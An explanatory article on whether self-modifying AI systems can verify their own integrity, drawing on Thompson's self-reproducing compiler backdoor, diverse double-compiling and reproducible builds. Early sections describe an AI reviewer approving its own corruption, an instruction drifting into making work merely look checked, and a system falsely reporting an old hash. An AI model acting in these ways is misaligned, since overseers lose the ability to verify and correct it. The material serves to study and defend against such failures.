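# Can a self-modifying AI system verify its own integrity without an independent reference?

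## What would it mean for an AI system to verify itself?

A self-modifying AI system is one that changes its own code, instructions or numerical parameters, or that produces the model that will replace it. Anyone who runs such a system needs to know whether it is still the system its makers specified, and the easiest way to find out is to have the system check itself. But any fault may be in the part that does the checking, a problem computer security researchers have known about since the 1980s.

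*ModularRSI* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that reviews its own changes to itself. The agent works on programming tasks, compares its successful and failed attempts at the same task, and then edits its own operating code and instructions. In one failed attempt, it had repeatedly declared the job complete without ever building the program, so it suggested a new rule that it should stop only after seeing a successful build, test or run. An edit of this kind has to pass three checks. First, scripts check that the altered code loads and fits the surrounding system. Then the same agent reads the edit and decides whether to keep it, under a prompt that describes the job as "reviewing a change you just made". Finally, the new version attempts two randomly chosen tasks, to catch crashes. An edit that passes becomes part of the agent, which then writes and reviews the next one.

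Without these gates, the agent's accuracy on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, fell from 52.4% to 48.3%, barely above the 47.6% it scored before any self-editing. But the review prompt covers only whether an edit would help and whether it fits particular tasks too closely. If an early edit made the agent slightly too lenient about some kind of change, the reviewer would have the same leniency and would approve later edits of that kind. The system would then *ratify* its own corruption, meaning that it would approve the corruption through its own checks. Nothing in the results of Wu and colleagues suggests that this happened, though accuracy scores are a poor way to detect it.

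### Code, weights and scaffold

Programmers write *source code*, which people can read. A *compiler* is a program that translates source code into an *executable*, a file of machine instructions that the computer runs and hardly anybody reads. Most of what a language model does comes from its *weights*, billions of numbers that no person wrote. *Training* adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the model's outputs fit a body of examples or earn a reward. The *scaffold*, which many papers call a harness, is the code, prompts and tools around a model that turn it into an agent. A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint that a fixed, public procedure computes from a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the file produces a quite different hash.

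*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold. A system can edit its own scaffold, rewrite its own weights, or work on the code and data used to build a successor.

ELITE (17 November 2026) is an example of scaffold editing, in which the model stays fixed while the agent changes the code around it. In each generation, the agent reads its own source code, proposes several improvements, builds each one separately on the same parent version, compares the resulting programs and combines a compatible selection into one descendant. Its score rose from 60.0% to 85.6% on 60 tasks from a software engineering benchmark, although no candidate's task results guided the process. Which changes survive depends on the model's own reading of the code and on fixed scripts that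 test whether the result compiles and runs. When the researchers removed the fixed filtering, performance collapsed. Hyperagents, described in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), goes further by making the component that generates the changes part of the same editable program.

Updating a model's weights normally means training it. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) blocked the usual training machinery and gave an open model with 27 billion weights a Python session in which it could read and overwrite those weights directly. One of its edits made it 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 mathematics problems it had never seen. In five of the eight sessions that produced this result, the model withdrew its edit.

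Work on a successor is the most common kind of self-modification in industry. It is also the least closed loop, because people still supervise it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code it was merging as of May 2026. A Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes before they merge, and a Claude judge decides whether coding sessions count as successes. By August, Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, up from none in February, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself* (2026). In *Athanor* (October 2026), four Claude Opus 5.5 agents write the data and training programs for a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base. This is the same type of work, although Qwen3-4B-Base is not a successor to Claude.

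### Integrity and alignment

Here, *integrity* means that the running system matches the one its makers specified. *Corruption* is any departure from that specification, whether somebody planted it, a fault caused it or the system learned it. Neither term implies anything about whether the specification is good. If a company specifies an assistant that talks customers out of refunds they are owed, an exact copy of that assistant has integrity, and an accidental edit that makes it honest is a corruption.

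Alignment is separate from integrity, and people disagree about how to define it. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* gives a common definition, getting an AI system to do what its user wants, and notes that an AI aligned in this sense with a scammer could run a phishing campaign for him. Integrity is a narrower question because it comes down to a comparison, and some comparisons have definite answers.

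Without integrity, it is hard to rely on earlier evidence that an AI system is safe, although integrity does not itself make the system safe. A laboratory's alignment tests provide evidence about the particular model it tested. If the weights have since changed or the scaffold has drifted, the results may no longer apply to the system that is running.

### Faults that reach the checker

Engineers have long dealt with random faults by duplicating machines. If two machines each give a wrong answer one time in a hundred, and their faults are independent, both are wrong at once only one time in ten thousand. In nearly every other case of error, the two machines disagree, which reveals the error.

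A second experiment by Fan and colleagues shows how well checking can work when the fault is of this kind. They took a copy of the 27-billion-weight model and overwrote eight rows of one of its matrices with noise 200 times as large as the usual spread of the values there. The copy then solved none of the test problems. The original model, told only that some values were corrupt, found the damaged matrix and wrote new values into it. The copy recovered to 33% on the mathematics problems, and it reached 83% of the original model's accuracy on image tasks that had played no part in the repair. Fan and colleagues compare this to a broken robot that fixes itself. That comparison is generous, because the model doing the repair was undamaged. It read only the damaged weights, but its own reasoning ran on intact ones, and the repair worked because the noise could not affect that reasoning.

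Systematic corruption affects the checker as well as the worker, because it comes from a cause they share, such as the same weights, training data or edited instructions. Their chances of error then can't be multiplied as if they were independent. If copies of one model share a blind spot that makes each of them wrong one time in a hundred, the chance that they are all wrong stays near one in a hundred however many copies vote. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Masked Erosion* (2026), a study of how the acceptance gates of self-improving agents lose redundant safeguards, compares replacing the underlying model to this kind of failure, because several barriers that all depended on the old model may fail together.

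Transformer gives an example of how such a corruption could arise without anyone planting it. If models shape their successors, an instruction that begins as "check your work carefully" may turn, over a few generations, into "make your work look carefully checked". A model that had drifted this far would easily pass its own review, because it would be reviewing by the drifted standard. In 1984, Ken Thompson described a planted corruption, a compiler *backdoor* (hidden behaviour that appears only on a trigger) that reinserted itself whenever anyone rebuilt the compiler from clean source. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) extends his question about trust to self-modifying agents, where the root of trust will often no longer be human.

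### A reference of 32 bytes

A system that may be corrupted can be checked against an *independent reference*, which is something the corruption could not have altered. The reference can be a second implementation written by other people, a secret key, a clock or a small checking program. It need not be intelligent or resemble the system. The *verifier* is the program, model or person that makes the comparison and decides whether the system is intact.

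A stored hash shows how small an independent reference can be. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, and it is designed to make it infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash. The makers can compute the hash when they finish the model, write it on a slip of paper, and keep it in a drawer. A year later, someone can compute the hash again from the weights in use. If the two hashes match, then for practical purposes no weight has changed. The check doesn't require anyone to understand the weights.

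When a system's weights are checked against a stored hash, keeping that hash out of the system's reach matters more than how it is computed. A system with write access to the stored hash can replace it along with the weights. A system that is only asked to report its own hash can repeat the old value from memory, even if its weights have changed. Something outside the system's control therefore has to recompute the hash, and it has to use the weights that are actually running, because an unmodified copy on disk doesn't show that the running weights are unmodified.

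### When the change is intended

Comparing hashes is nearly enough to verify a system that should stay the same. But a self-modifying system is meant to change, so its hash will differ after every update, good or bad, and the comparison will show only that the system changed. It would not distinguish between two edits in experiments by Fan and colleagues. The 27-billion-weight model edited itself and improved, while its 9-billion-weight sibling, with the same task and tools, ran 18 tests on its own edits, submitted one anyway, and fell from 47.5% accuracy to zero.

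The difficulty is that the makers of a self-modifying system cannot specify its final bytes in advance, because they built the system to search for them. They can specify which parts must not change, what process may produce a change, and how the result must perform on certain tests.

One response is to divide the system into a fixed part and an editable part. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), a research agent from October, the editable files include the prompt of the component that makes the edits. A fixed kernel sits outside them and requires its own files to stay identical byte for byte, which is the same kind of comparison a hash makes. It tests changes to the editable files instead, grading each candidate on two sets of tasks and rejecting it if either score drops by more than a small noise margin. A human reviews any gain above 0.3, since a gain that large may not be a real improvement.

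How much tests can show about a system's integrity depends first on who controls them. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a gate whose criteria the improving system cannot edit. The gate measures externally verified correctness and ignores the model's stated confidence, and it rejected a poisoned candidate that had become more confident but not more correct. *AskALCF* (2026), a support system for users of a supercomputing centre, tests each change against a frozen set of expert answers, and human reviewers decide what goes into production. These frozen answers are also an independent reference, because edits to the agent cannot alter them. They cover far less than a hash, though, because they check only the agent's answers to the questions in the set, while a hash covers every bit of a file.

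*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives J(A ⊕ c) > J(A) as the condition for adopting a change *c* to an agent *A*, where J is the agent's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, over the tasks its users bring. If *c* raises the reward by 0.05 on ordinary tasks but also installs a backdoor that ruins one task in a thousand, J still rises by at least 0.999 × 0.05 − 0.001 × 1, or about 0.049. The change meets the condition even though it corrupts the agent, because the condition requires only that the agent improve on average. A validation set of 200 tasks drawn at random would have about an 82% chance of containing no task that triggers the backdoor.

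Better tests narrow this gap, but no automatic test closes it in general. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no test that always finishes can both accept every change that improves an arbitrary program and reject every change that doesn't. A test can still be safe if it is strict enough to reject some real improvements too, and in practice most tests will have to be that strict.

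One way to check a self-modifying system is to have it report on its own integrity. The system made the change, can explain it, and may understand its own code better than any reviewer. *Self-attestation* is a statement or test result about a system's integrity that the system itself produces. When is self-attestation informative? When it isn't, what must be kept outside the system for a comparison to be meaningful?

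## How can a compiler hide a backdoor from its own source code?

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version builds the next. Such a compiler is an early and simple example of a system that produces its own successor. One simple way to test its integrity is to rebuild it from its published source code, using the process that supposedly produced the executable in use, and see whether the result matches that executable. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, calls this a *regeneration check*. The check cannot detect the *trusting-trust attack* that Ken Thompson described, in which a backdoor in the compiler reinserts itself during the rebuild.

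The idea comes from Paul Karger and Roger Schell's 1974 security evaluation of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. As Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later*, they had hidden backdoors in the system's executable files. The natural remedy was for customers to recompile everything from source, and the Pentagon's contract required the manufacturer, Honeywell, to supply the source for this purpose. But Karger and Schell saw that a corrupted compiler could insert backdoors into the operating system while compiling it. The compiler could also detect when it was compiling itself and copy the corruption into the new version.

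Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, built a working version at Bell Labs about a year later. He described it in his Turing Award lecture of October 1983, published as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He kept the code, and said at a conference in 2023 that nobody had ever asked him for it. Russ Cox, a programmer who works on the Go language, then asked for it and published it with line-by-line notes in *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023). The code is 99 lines of C and a 20-line script.

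### Thompson's three stages

Thompson began with a program that prints its own source code. This looks impossible at first, because a program that stores a copy of its text would need a copy inside the copy, and so on. The solution is to store the text once, with a gap in it, and to fill the gap with the stored text. Cox gives an example in the language Python:

`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

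The first half stores a template under the name `s`. The second half replaces the template's `%r` with the template itself in quotation marks and turns `%%` into a single `%`. The output is identical to the original line. Thompson pointed out that such a program can carry any amount of "excess baggage" and will reproduce that too.

His second stage used a harmless example. In C, a programmer types `\n` inside a piece of text to mean a new line, which the computer stores as character number 10. The C compiler's source contains a rule that turns a backslash followed by n into `'\n'`. The rule is circular, and the number 10 appears nowhere in it. It works only because the executable that compiles the rule already contains the number and copies it into the new compiler.

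To show how such a number gets in, Thompson added `\v`, the vertical tab, which is character number 11. The existing compiler rejects a rule that produces `'\v'` because it has no value for that symbol. So the programmer writes 11 in the rule, compiles the source, installs the result, and then replaces 11 with `'\v'`. The source no longer contains the number, but every later compiler built this way will. Thompson wrote that this was as close to a "learning" program as he had seen.

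The third stage hides a backdoor in the same way. Thompson first changed the compiler so that, when it compiled the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a secret password as well as the user's real one. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he made a second change. When the altered compiler compiled its own source, it inserted both changes, using the self-printing trick to reproduce their text. He compiled the altered source once, installed the executable and deleted the changes from the source.

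Thompson's code recognises the login program and the compiler with a simple check of each line of source as the compiler reads it. When it finds the line in the login program that encrypts the typed password, it adds a few statements that accept the password "codenih". When it finds three particular lines of the compiler's source in order, it inserts calls to itself and adds its own text at the end. It does nothing when a programmer asks the compiler to display the source after preliminary processing, because the extra lines would be visible in the output.

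### Why the rebuilt compiler matches

In a shortened form of Wheeler's notation, compile(*x*, *k*) is the executable that compiler *k* produces from source *x*. Let *s* be the compiler's clean source and *c* the honest executable, so that compile(*s*, *c*) = *c*. Let *s′* be the attacker's source, which is *s* with the two changes, and let *c′* = compile(*s′*, *c*) be the corrupted executable. The two compilers behave as follows.

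| Source | Output of *c* | Output of *c′* |
|---|---|---|
| The login program | An honest login program | A login program with a secret password |
| *s*, the clean compiler source | *c* | *c′* |
| Any other program | An honest executable | The same honest executable |

The middle row is the important one. When *c′* receives *s*, it adds the two changes and compiles *s′* instead, and its output is what the honest compiler would have produced from *s′*. Therefore

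compile(*s*, *c′*) = compile(*s′*, *c*) = *c′*.

The first equality depends on the self-printing trick, because *c′* must contain the text of changes that include that same text. The second is the definition of *c′*.

Both *c* and *c′* are *fixed points* of rebuilding from *s*, meaning that compiling *s* with either one reproduces that executable. The regeneration check tests only for this property, so both pass, and a match doesn't indicate which one is running. A successful rebuild is a form of self-attestation, which here gives the same result for the honest and corrupted systems.

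Cox ran the attack on an emulator of 1970s Unix. The honest compiler was 10,724 bytes long and the corrupted one 12,918. When the corrupted compiler compiled the clean source, it produced another file of the same size as itself. The two files differed in six bytes, but only because the executable includes the name of its source file and Cox had given the attacker's version a different name. The next rebuild produced an exact copy of the compiler that built it. He then rebuilt the compiler and the login program from clean source and logged in to the administrator's account with the password "codenih".

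Compiler developers often use a longer version of the check, called the *bootstrap test*. They compile the source with an existing compiler, use the result to compile the source again, use that result to compile it a third time, and compare the last two executables. If the existing compiler is *c′*, every executable in the chain is *c′* and the test passes. *Compiler Verification Revisited* (Goerigk, 2000) proves in a formal model that verifying a compiler's source cannot guarantee a correct executable, and constructs a corrupted compiler that passes the bootstrap test. *Formal Compiler Verification with ACL2* (Würthinger, 2006) presents a simplified version of this corrupted compiler that needs only two extra conditions in the main function, plus the self-reproducing text.

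The regeneration check will still expose an attacker who swapped one executable for another without making the change reproduce itself, but a match rules out only these simpler attacks. Wheeler also uses the check as an experimental control, because a mismatch often means that somebody failed to record the exact settings of the original build, rather than that an attack took place.

### What each inspection would need

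Reading the source doesn't reveal the backdoor because the backdoor isn't in the source. A reviewer can correctly approve *s*, but the computer runs *c′*. To trust the executable, the reviewer also needs separate evidence that it corresponds to the source.

Rebuilding from source fails when the builder uses *c′* or one of its descendants, but would succeed with a compiler from outside that line. In the 1970s, such a compiler was hard to arrange. John Mashey, who worked on one of the machines that received Thompson's compiler, recalled that C was changing so fast that an old compiler could seldom compile the newest compiler source (reposted in Plotnick, 1983, *Need trojan horse info*). Users therefore had to take the new executable along with the source, which he said helped the trap considerably. According to Karger and Schell, the highest class of the US government's later security criteria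 required developers to build new versions with a compiler under strict configuration control. That protects the compiler from later tampering, provided it was clean when the controls began.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor with a narrow trigger. The corrupted login program accepts correct passwords and rejects wrong ones, except that it also accepts "codenih". A tester who tried random strings of seven lower-case letters would have about one chance in eight billion per attempt of hitting it. The tester would need to know the trigger or have a way to find it without guessing.

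Inspecting the executable is more promising, because the backdoor is there. An inspector would normally use a *disassembler*, a program that turns machine code into readable instructions. But if *c′* compiled the disassembler, it could have added code that leaves the backdoor out of the listing. Schneier (2006), in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, and Wheeler both write that Thompson's compiler did this, which is doubtful because the code that Cox published alters only the login program and the compiler, and Thompson's lecture doesn't mention a rigged disassembler. The attack is still possible in principle, so the inspector needs a disassembler that *c′* could not have altered, on a machine whose other software *c′* could not have altered either. Somebody must then read the output, and Wheeler considers repeated close review of an industrial compiler's executable impractical.

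### The compiler that grew

Thompson also tried the attack on colleagues in the Programmer's Workbench group, which ran its own Unix machines at Bell Labs. McIlroy (2021) recalls in the mailing-list thread *Thompson trojan put into practice* that someone in that group noticed an experimental compiler on the research group's machine and copied it, but Thompson says he arranged the theft. Ritchie (1982) wrote in *Joy of reproduction*, before the lecture, that the backdoor lasted several months.

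People remember the backdoor's discovery differently. Thompson (2021), in the same thread, wrote that a bug in his code made the compiler grow by one byte each time PWB rebuilt it. The group experimented until they broke the self-copying part, and he wasn't sure they ever understood what they had found. Mashey wrote in 1982 that a function name gave the backdoor away because it appeared in the executable's symbol table, a list of the names a program uses, but nowhere in the source. They could both be right, since Linderman (2021) remembers a colleague listing the compiler's symbols, possibly because of the extra byte. The growth is fairly well supported, since Thompson is describing his own mistake and had told Cox the same thing years earlier, but it is less certain that the growth led to the discovery.

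According to Cox, the bug added an empty byte to the stored text with each rebuild. Unix at the time rounded executables up to an even length, so the file must have grown by two bytes every second rebuild. Thompson did not keep that version, and the code that Cox ran copies itself exactly.

The buggy compiler was not a fixed point. Rebuilding *c′*₁ gave a slightly different *c′*₂, then *c′*₃, and so on, so a regeneration check would have caught the difference within two rebuilds. The check can therefore expose a corruption that copies itself badly. A flaw also exposed one of Karger and Schell's own backdoors. Honeywell had unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon, and nobody noticed it until about a year after their report, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. These cases give little idea of how often people would find a backdoor without such a flaw, because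 undiscovered backdoors are missing from the record.

### How far Thompson's moral goes

"You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," Thompson concluded. He added that he could have attacked an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode instead, and that such bugs become harder to detect at lower levels. Nobody can follow his advice literally, because even someone who wrote every program on a computer, including the compiler, would still rely on a processor that other people designed. The lecture's subtitle suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software.

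Thompson's demonstration shows that inspecting the source code, however closely, is not enough on its own, and that any check depends on something the checker has not checked. It doesn't show that the attack has no defence, although in 2006 Schneier described that belief as part of the lore of computer security. It also leaves open how small the unchecked part can be, and whether one check can test what another relies on.

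The attack can also fail because it has to recognise source code that programmers have not yet written. Thompson's version looked for exact lines, so a programmer who reworded the password line in the login program would have disabled the backdoor there without knowing it existed. If the lines it looked for in the compiler's source changed, the next rebuild would produce a compiler without the malicious code. Wheeler warns against relying on such changes, because an attacker can add many separate triggers and needs only some of them to survive.

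A more basic weakness is that *c′* can corrupt only what it compiles. The equation compile(*s*, *c′*) = *c′* does not determine what a different compiler would produce from *s*. Diverse double-compiling, the defence that Wheeler developed in detail, exploits this.

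## How do a second compiler and independent rebuilds expose the backdoor?

Rebuilding a corrupted compiler from clean source with an unrelated compiler prevents the backdoor from copying itself. But it is hard to tell whether the rebuilt compiler and the installed one are the same, because two unrelated compilers almost never turn the same source into the same bytes. *Diverse double-compiling* (DDC) solves this problem by compiling twice. Henry Spencer described the idea in a very short posting in 1998. Wheeler developed it fully, proved that it works under stated assumptions, and tested it on four compilers.

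### Compiling twice

Wheeler calls the executable under test *cA* and its claimed source *sA*. Some earlier compiler supposedly built *cA*, and this parent has its own source, *sP*, which is often just an older version of *sA*. The tester also needs a second compiler, *cT*, that can compile *sP*. The test consists of two compilations:

stage1 = compile(*sP*, *cT*)

stage2 = compile(*sA*, stage1)

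The tester then compares stage2 with *cA* bit for bit.

Many compilers build themselves, in which case *sP* and *sA* are the same source, *s*. Let *c* again be the honest executable and *c′* the corrupted one. Each reproduces itself when it compiles *s*.

Suppose the installed compiler is the honest *c*. When *cT* compiles *s*, the result, stage1, is a working copy of the compiler that *s* describes. Its machine code bears the marks of *cT*, so comparing it with *c* would be useless. But stage1 and *c* follow the same source, so they translate programs in the same way. When stage1 compiles *s*, it therefore produces the same file that *c* would:

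stage2 = compile(*s*, stage1) = compile(*s*, *c*) = *c*.

The second compilation has removed the marks of *cT*, and the files match.

If the installed compiler is *c′*, the procedure still never runs it, so stage2 is still *c* and the comparison fails. For the Unix compilers that Cox revived, a tester with a suitable second compiler would get a stage2 of 10,724 bytes, while the installed compiler is 12,918 bytes.

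DDC doesn't require different compilers to produce the same executable from the same source. Wheeler's example is a short C program that prints the result of 2+2. Two C compilers will almost certainly turn it into different executables, but both executables will print 4. In DDC, the compiler's source takes the place of this program, and the output is another executable instead of a number. The second compiler may even generate code for a different type of processor. Stage1 then runs on that processor but still produces code for the original one, because *s* specifies that.

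A rigged *cT* can upset the test in two ways, as the last two rows of this table show.

| Installed compiler | What *cT* does with *s* | stage2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c*, honest | Translates it accurately | *c* | Match |
| *c′*, corrupted | Translates it accurately | *c* | Mismatch |
| *c′*, corrupted | Adds the same changes that *c′* adds | *c′* | Match |
| *c*, honest | Adds the same changes that *c′* adds | *c′* | Mismatch |

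The corrupted compiler passes the test only if *cT* recognises the source of another compiler and adds changes that lead to exactly the bytes of *c′*. If a different backdoor in *cT* interfered with the test, the files would almost certainly differ, and the tester would have a reason to investigate.

### What the proofs establish

Wheeler wrote the argument in formal logic and used a program called Prover9 to search for proofs. He used a separate program, Ivy, to check every step, and a third, Mace4, to confirm that the assumptions don't contradict one another.

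The first proof, which is 19 lines long, shows that if stage2 equals *cA*, then *cA* exactly corresponds to *sA*, meaning that it does what the source specifies and nothing else. The proof assumes that *cT* translates *sP* accurately, and that *sP*, once accurately translated, is a compiler that translates *sA* accurately. Then stage1 translates *sA* accurately, so stage2 corresponds to *sA*. If *cA* is identical to stage2, it corresponds to *sA* too.

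The test would be of little use if honest compilers usually failed it, but the second proof shows that they pass under normal conditions. The proof assumes that *cA* came from its claimed parent, that the parent corresponds to *sP*, and that *sP* describes a *deterministic* and *portable* program. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. A portable one uses only features that all the compilers involved treat alike. The C standard, for example, guarantees only that an ordinary integer can hold 16-bit values, so two honest compilers may disagree about a program that adds one to 2,147,483,648. The parent needs these properties only while it compiles *sA*.

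The third proof covers the common case in which an earlier compiler built the parent. If that compiler translated *sP* accurately, the parent corresponds to *sP*, and the tester no longer has to assume that it does.

A mismatch is only weak evidence of an attack, because it shows that at least one of the second proof's assumptions is false but not which one. Somebody may have tampered with the compiler, or the tester may have used the wrong settings. An uncorrupted compiler can also fail the test because somebody added unused bytes to the end of the file. Only the second proof requires the parent to be deterministic and portable, so a parent that isn't can cause a false alarm but can't make a corrupted compiler pass. A match is strong evidence of integrity, because a corrupted compiler can pass only if one of the first proof's assumptions is false or the test equipment fails.

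A rigged operating system could alter stage1 as *cT* writes it, and a rigged comparison program could report that different files match. Wheeler therefore requires a trusted environment, a trusted comparison program and a trusted way of obtaining the files. The second compiler must also handle the language *sP* is written in, including any nonstandard extensions *sP* uses.

### Trusted for one job

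Wheeler calls a program *trusted* when there is good reason to believe that nothing in it would change the result of this particular test. The second compiler can be slow and full of bugs. It can even contain backdoors aimed at banking software, as long as they do nothing when it compiles *sP*.

Even if *cT* is trusted, it may be unsuitable for daily work because it may be slow or support only the features that *sP* needs. A simple compiler is also much easier to verify than one with many optimisations. The more important reason not to use *cT* for everything is that an attacker would then target it, and nobody would have anything to compare it with. When a tester uses *cT* only as a check, the attacker has to put matching backdoors in both compilers.

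The defender can also pick the second compiler after the attack has taken place, or even write a new one, as *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* points out. The attacker would have to guess which compilers future testers will use and corrupt them all in advance. A government or company could also keep a compiler secret and use it only for this test.

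Wheeler's dissertation suggests several ways to make a matching backdoor less likely. The two compilers should share no code, and ideally neither should have built any ancestor of the other. The tester can use a different operating system and processor, or have a program reword the source before *cT* compiles it, so that a trigger that depends on particular lines will not activate. A compiler much older than the one under test is also unlikely to contain a trigger for source code that did not exist yet. This works only if the old copy is authentic, so Wheeler recommends using protected original media and comparing copies that different people have kept.

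The tester could also run DDC on *cT* itself, but this would need yet another compiler. The chain must either end with a compiler the tester trusts for other reasons or loop back on itself. DDC therefore still requires trust, but much less of it, because users no longer need one particular compiler to be clean. They need only that two compilers, one of which they choose themselves, don't carry matching backdoors. An independent reference can thus expose corruption in a system even if it is worse than that system in almost every respect.

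### The objection from N-version programming

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in an experiment that such programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would by chance. Two separately written compilers might share mistakes too, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that both are correct.

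Wheeler replies that DDC looks for a different kind of fault. Knight and Leveson's programmers were all trying to meet the same specification, and they made mistakes on the same difficult parts of it. A corrupted compiler follows a different specification, because somebody wrote it to mistranslate certain programs. A backdoor that reproduces itself takes clever programming, so two compilers are unlikely to acquire the same one by accident. DDC also uses only the pair *sP* and *sA* as inputs, while Knight and Leveson tested whether their programs always agreed on a million inputs.

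Their finding does apply when both compilers have the same accidental bug that affects how they translate that pair. DDC would then report a match for an executable that doesn't follow its source. Wheeler expects this to be rare because developers test mature compilers heavily, often by having them compile themselves. He adds that DDC is meant to catch deliberate attacks, not to prove a compiler correct.

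This answers the objection for accidents, but not for an attacker who deliberately compromises both compilers. Wheeler excludes that case by definition, because such a *cT* would not count as trusted. The tester has to justify that exclusion with evidence about who wrote *cT* and how the tester obtained it.

### tcc, Lisp and GCC

Wheeler first tried DDC on the Tiny C Compiler (tcc), using a version of GCC, the standard compiler on most Linux systems, as *cT*. Tcc passed the regeneration check but failed the DDC comparison, although nobody had tampered with it. It took Wheeler much effort to find out why.

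One cause was a bug in how tcc handled negative numbers. On the processor he was using, an instruction can store a number between −128 and 127 in one byte instead of four, and tcc tests whether a number is small enough. The bug broke this test whenever tcc had compiled itself, so the self-compiled tcc wrote some instructions in six bytes, while the copy built by GCC wrote equivalent three-byte instructions. The other cause was that tcc reserved 12 bytes for certain constants but filled only 10, so the remaining two held whatever happened to be in memory.

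Wheeler changed the source to avoid both problems, and stage2 then matched tcc exactly. To check the original version too, he treated it as a later version of the patched one, inspected the few lines that differed, and compiled once more. The leftover bytes were harmless because nothing reads them. The bug with negative numbers could make tcc generate incorrect code for some programs, but when tcc compiled itself, it only made a few instructions longer than necessary. DDC exposed both faults because it requires the binaries to match bit for bit.

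The second trial used a real self-reproducing backdoor. Wheeler took the honest and corrupted compilers that Goerigk had written for his formal study and adapted them to Common Lisp. Both compilers correctly compiled a program for calculating factorials and reproduced themselves from the clean source. Wheeler then ran DDC with an ordinary Lisp system, GNU Clisp, as *cT*. The result matched the honest compiler and differed from the corrupted one. A listing of the differences quickly revealed code that looked for a login program, which an honest compiler has no reason to contain.

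Wheeler used GCC to test whether the method works on a large compiler. He and his colleague Aaron Hatcher first tried to check the copies of GCC that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution. They couldn't regenerate these copies because the Fedora project hadn't recorded everything that went into the original builds, some of which depended on software it didn't distribute. Wheeler therefore built and tested his own copy of GCC 3.0.4, with Intel's C compiler as *cT*. He picked this old version partly because Intel's compiler couldn't compile several newer ones. The build process writes the full path of the working directory into the finished compiler, so both builds had to use the same path.

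The test succeeded, and Wheeler presented it as proof that DDC works on an industrial compiler. He had built this copy of GCC for the test, so the result is little evidence about the copies other people were using at the time. He also tested only the C compiler itself and trusted the assembler, the linker and the standard library. Of the four compilers he tested, only the corrupted Lisp compiler had a backdoor, and that compiler was very small. The evidence that DDC works on a large, corrupted compiler therefore comes more from the proofs than from any trial.

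### What a match leaves open

A match shows that the executable corresponds to its source. Somebody still has to read the source, because a backdoor written there will pass DDC, as will behaviour that the makers intended but users may dislike. Wheeler mentions a 2016 discovery that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was adding calls to a data-collection service to the programs it compiled, without clear documentation. DDC typically wouldn't detect this, because it would show at most that the compiler did what its makers wrote it to do. A match still makes the remaining work much easier, since programmers read source every day.

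The same reasoning applies to hardware in principle, but hardware is harder to check because the tester would need to establish that two chips are equal, and chips can't be compared exactly as files can. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a sabotaged processor called A2, whose backdoor can be as small as a single logic gate and responds only to an unlikely sequence of events. A single employee at a chip factory could plant it. A newer X-ray technique may eventually let designers compare a finished chip with its plans without destroying it. Companies that license parts of chip designs also create a legal obstacle, because they often forbid customers to find out what those parts contain.

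### Independent rebuilds

Most people download finished executables instead of compiling the source themselves, and an attacker can tamper with these executables even when the source and the compiler are both clean. Malware called SUNSPOT inserted a backdoor into the software company SolarWinds' Orion product during the build. Anyone who had repeated the build elsewhere and compared the results could have noticed the backdoor, but only if untampered builds normally come out identical.

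A build with this property is a *reproducible build*. Under the accepted definition, which Levsen (2026) gives in *reproduce.debian.net*, any party can recreate every specified file bit for bit from the same source, build environment and build instructions. The most common obstacle is that many build tools write the current time into their output, so two builds a minute apart will differ. Other tools record the name of the directory, as GCC did for Wheeler.

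Levsen works on reproducibility in Debian, a large Linux distribution that volunteers maintain. When Debian's own machines build a package, they produce a file describing how they built it. Levsen runs a service that uses this file to repeat the build and compares the result with the package Debian distributes. Other people run the same software independently, and Levsen counted five or six such installations for Debian in May 2026. He encourages more people to run it, asking his audience whether they really want to put all their trust in him.

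At that time, the service could exactly reproduce 97.2% of packages for ordinary PC processors and 98.3% of packages that run on any processor for the next Debian release, forky. For the previous release, trixie, the figure for PC processors fell from 96.5% in July 2025 (Levsen, 2025, *reproduce.debian.net*) to 95.6% ten months later.

Reproducible Builds, the project that coordinates much of this work, also runs a stricter test that builds each forky package twice under deliberately different conditions. On PC processors, 36,485 packages (95.4%) come out identical. This test is good at finding fragile packages, but it doesn't check the files that users install. The project's May report explains that only trying to reproduce those files can reveal a compromised build system (Reproducible Builds, 2026).

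In the same month, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian's software would now block a new package from the next release if the service couldn't reproduce it. The rule also blocks existing packages that used to be reproducible and no longer are. Older packages that were never reproducible can stay for now, and the release team can grant exceptions. A date in the package probably causes most failures to reproduce, so a failure isn't proof of a backdoor. But an attacker could hide a backdoor more easily in such a package, because a rebuild already differs from the original.

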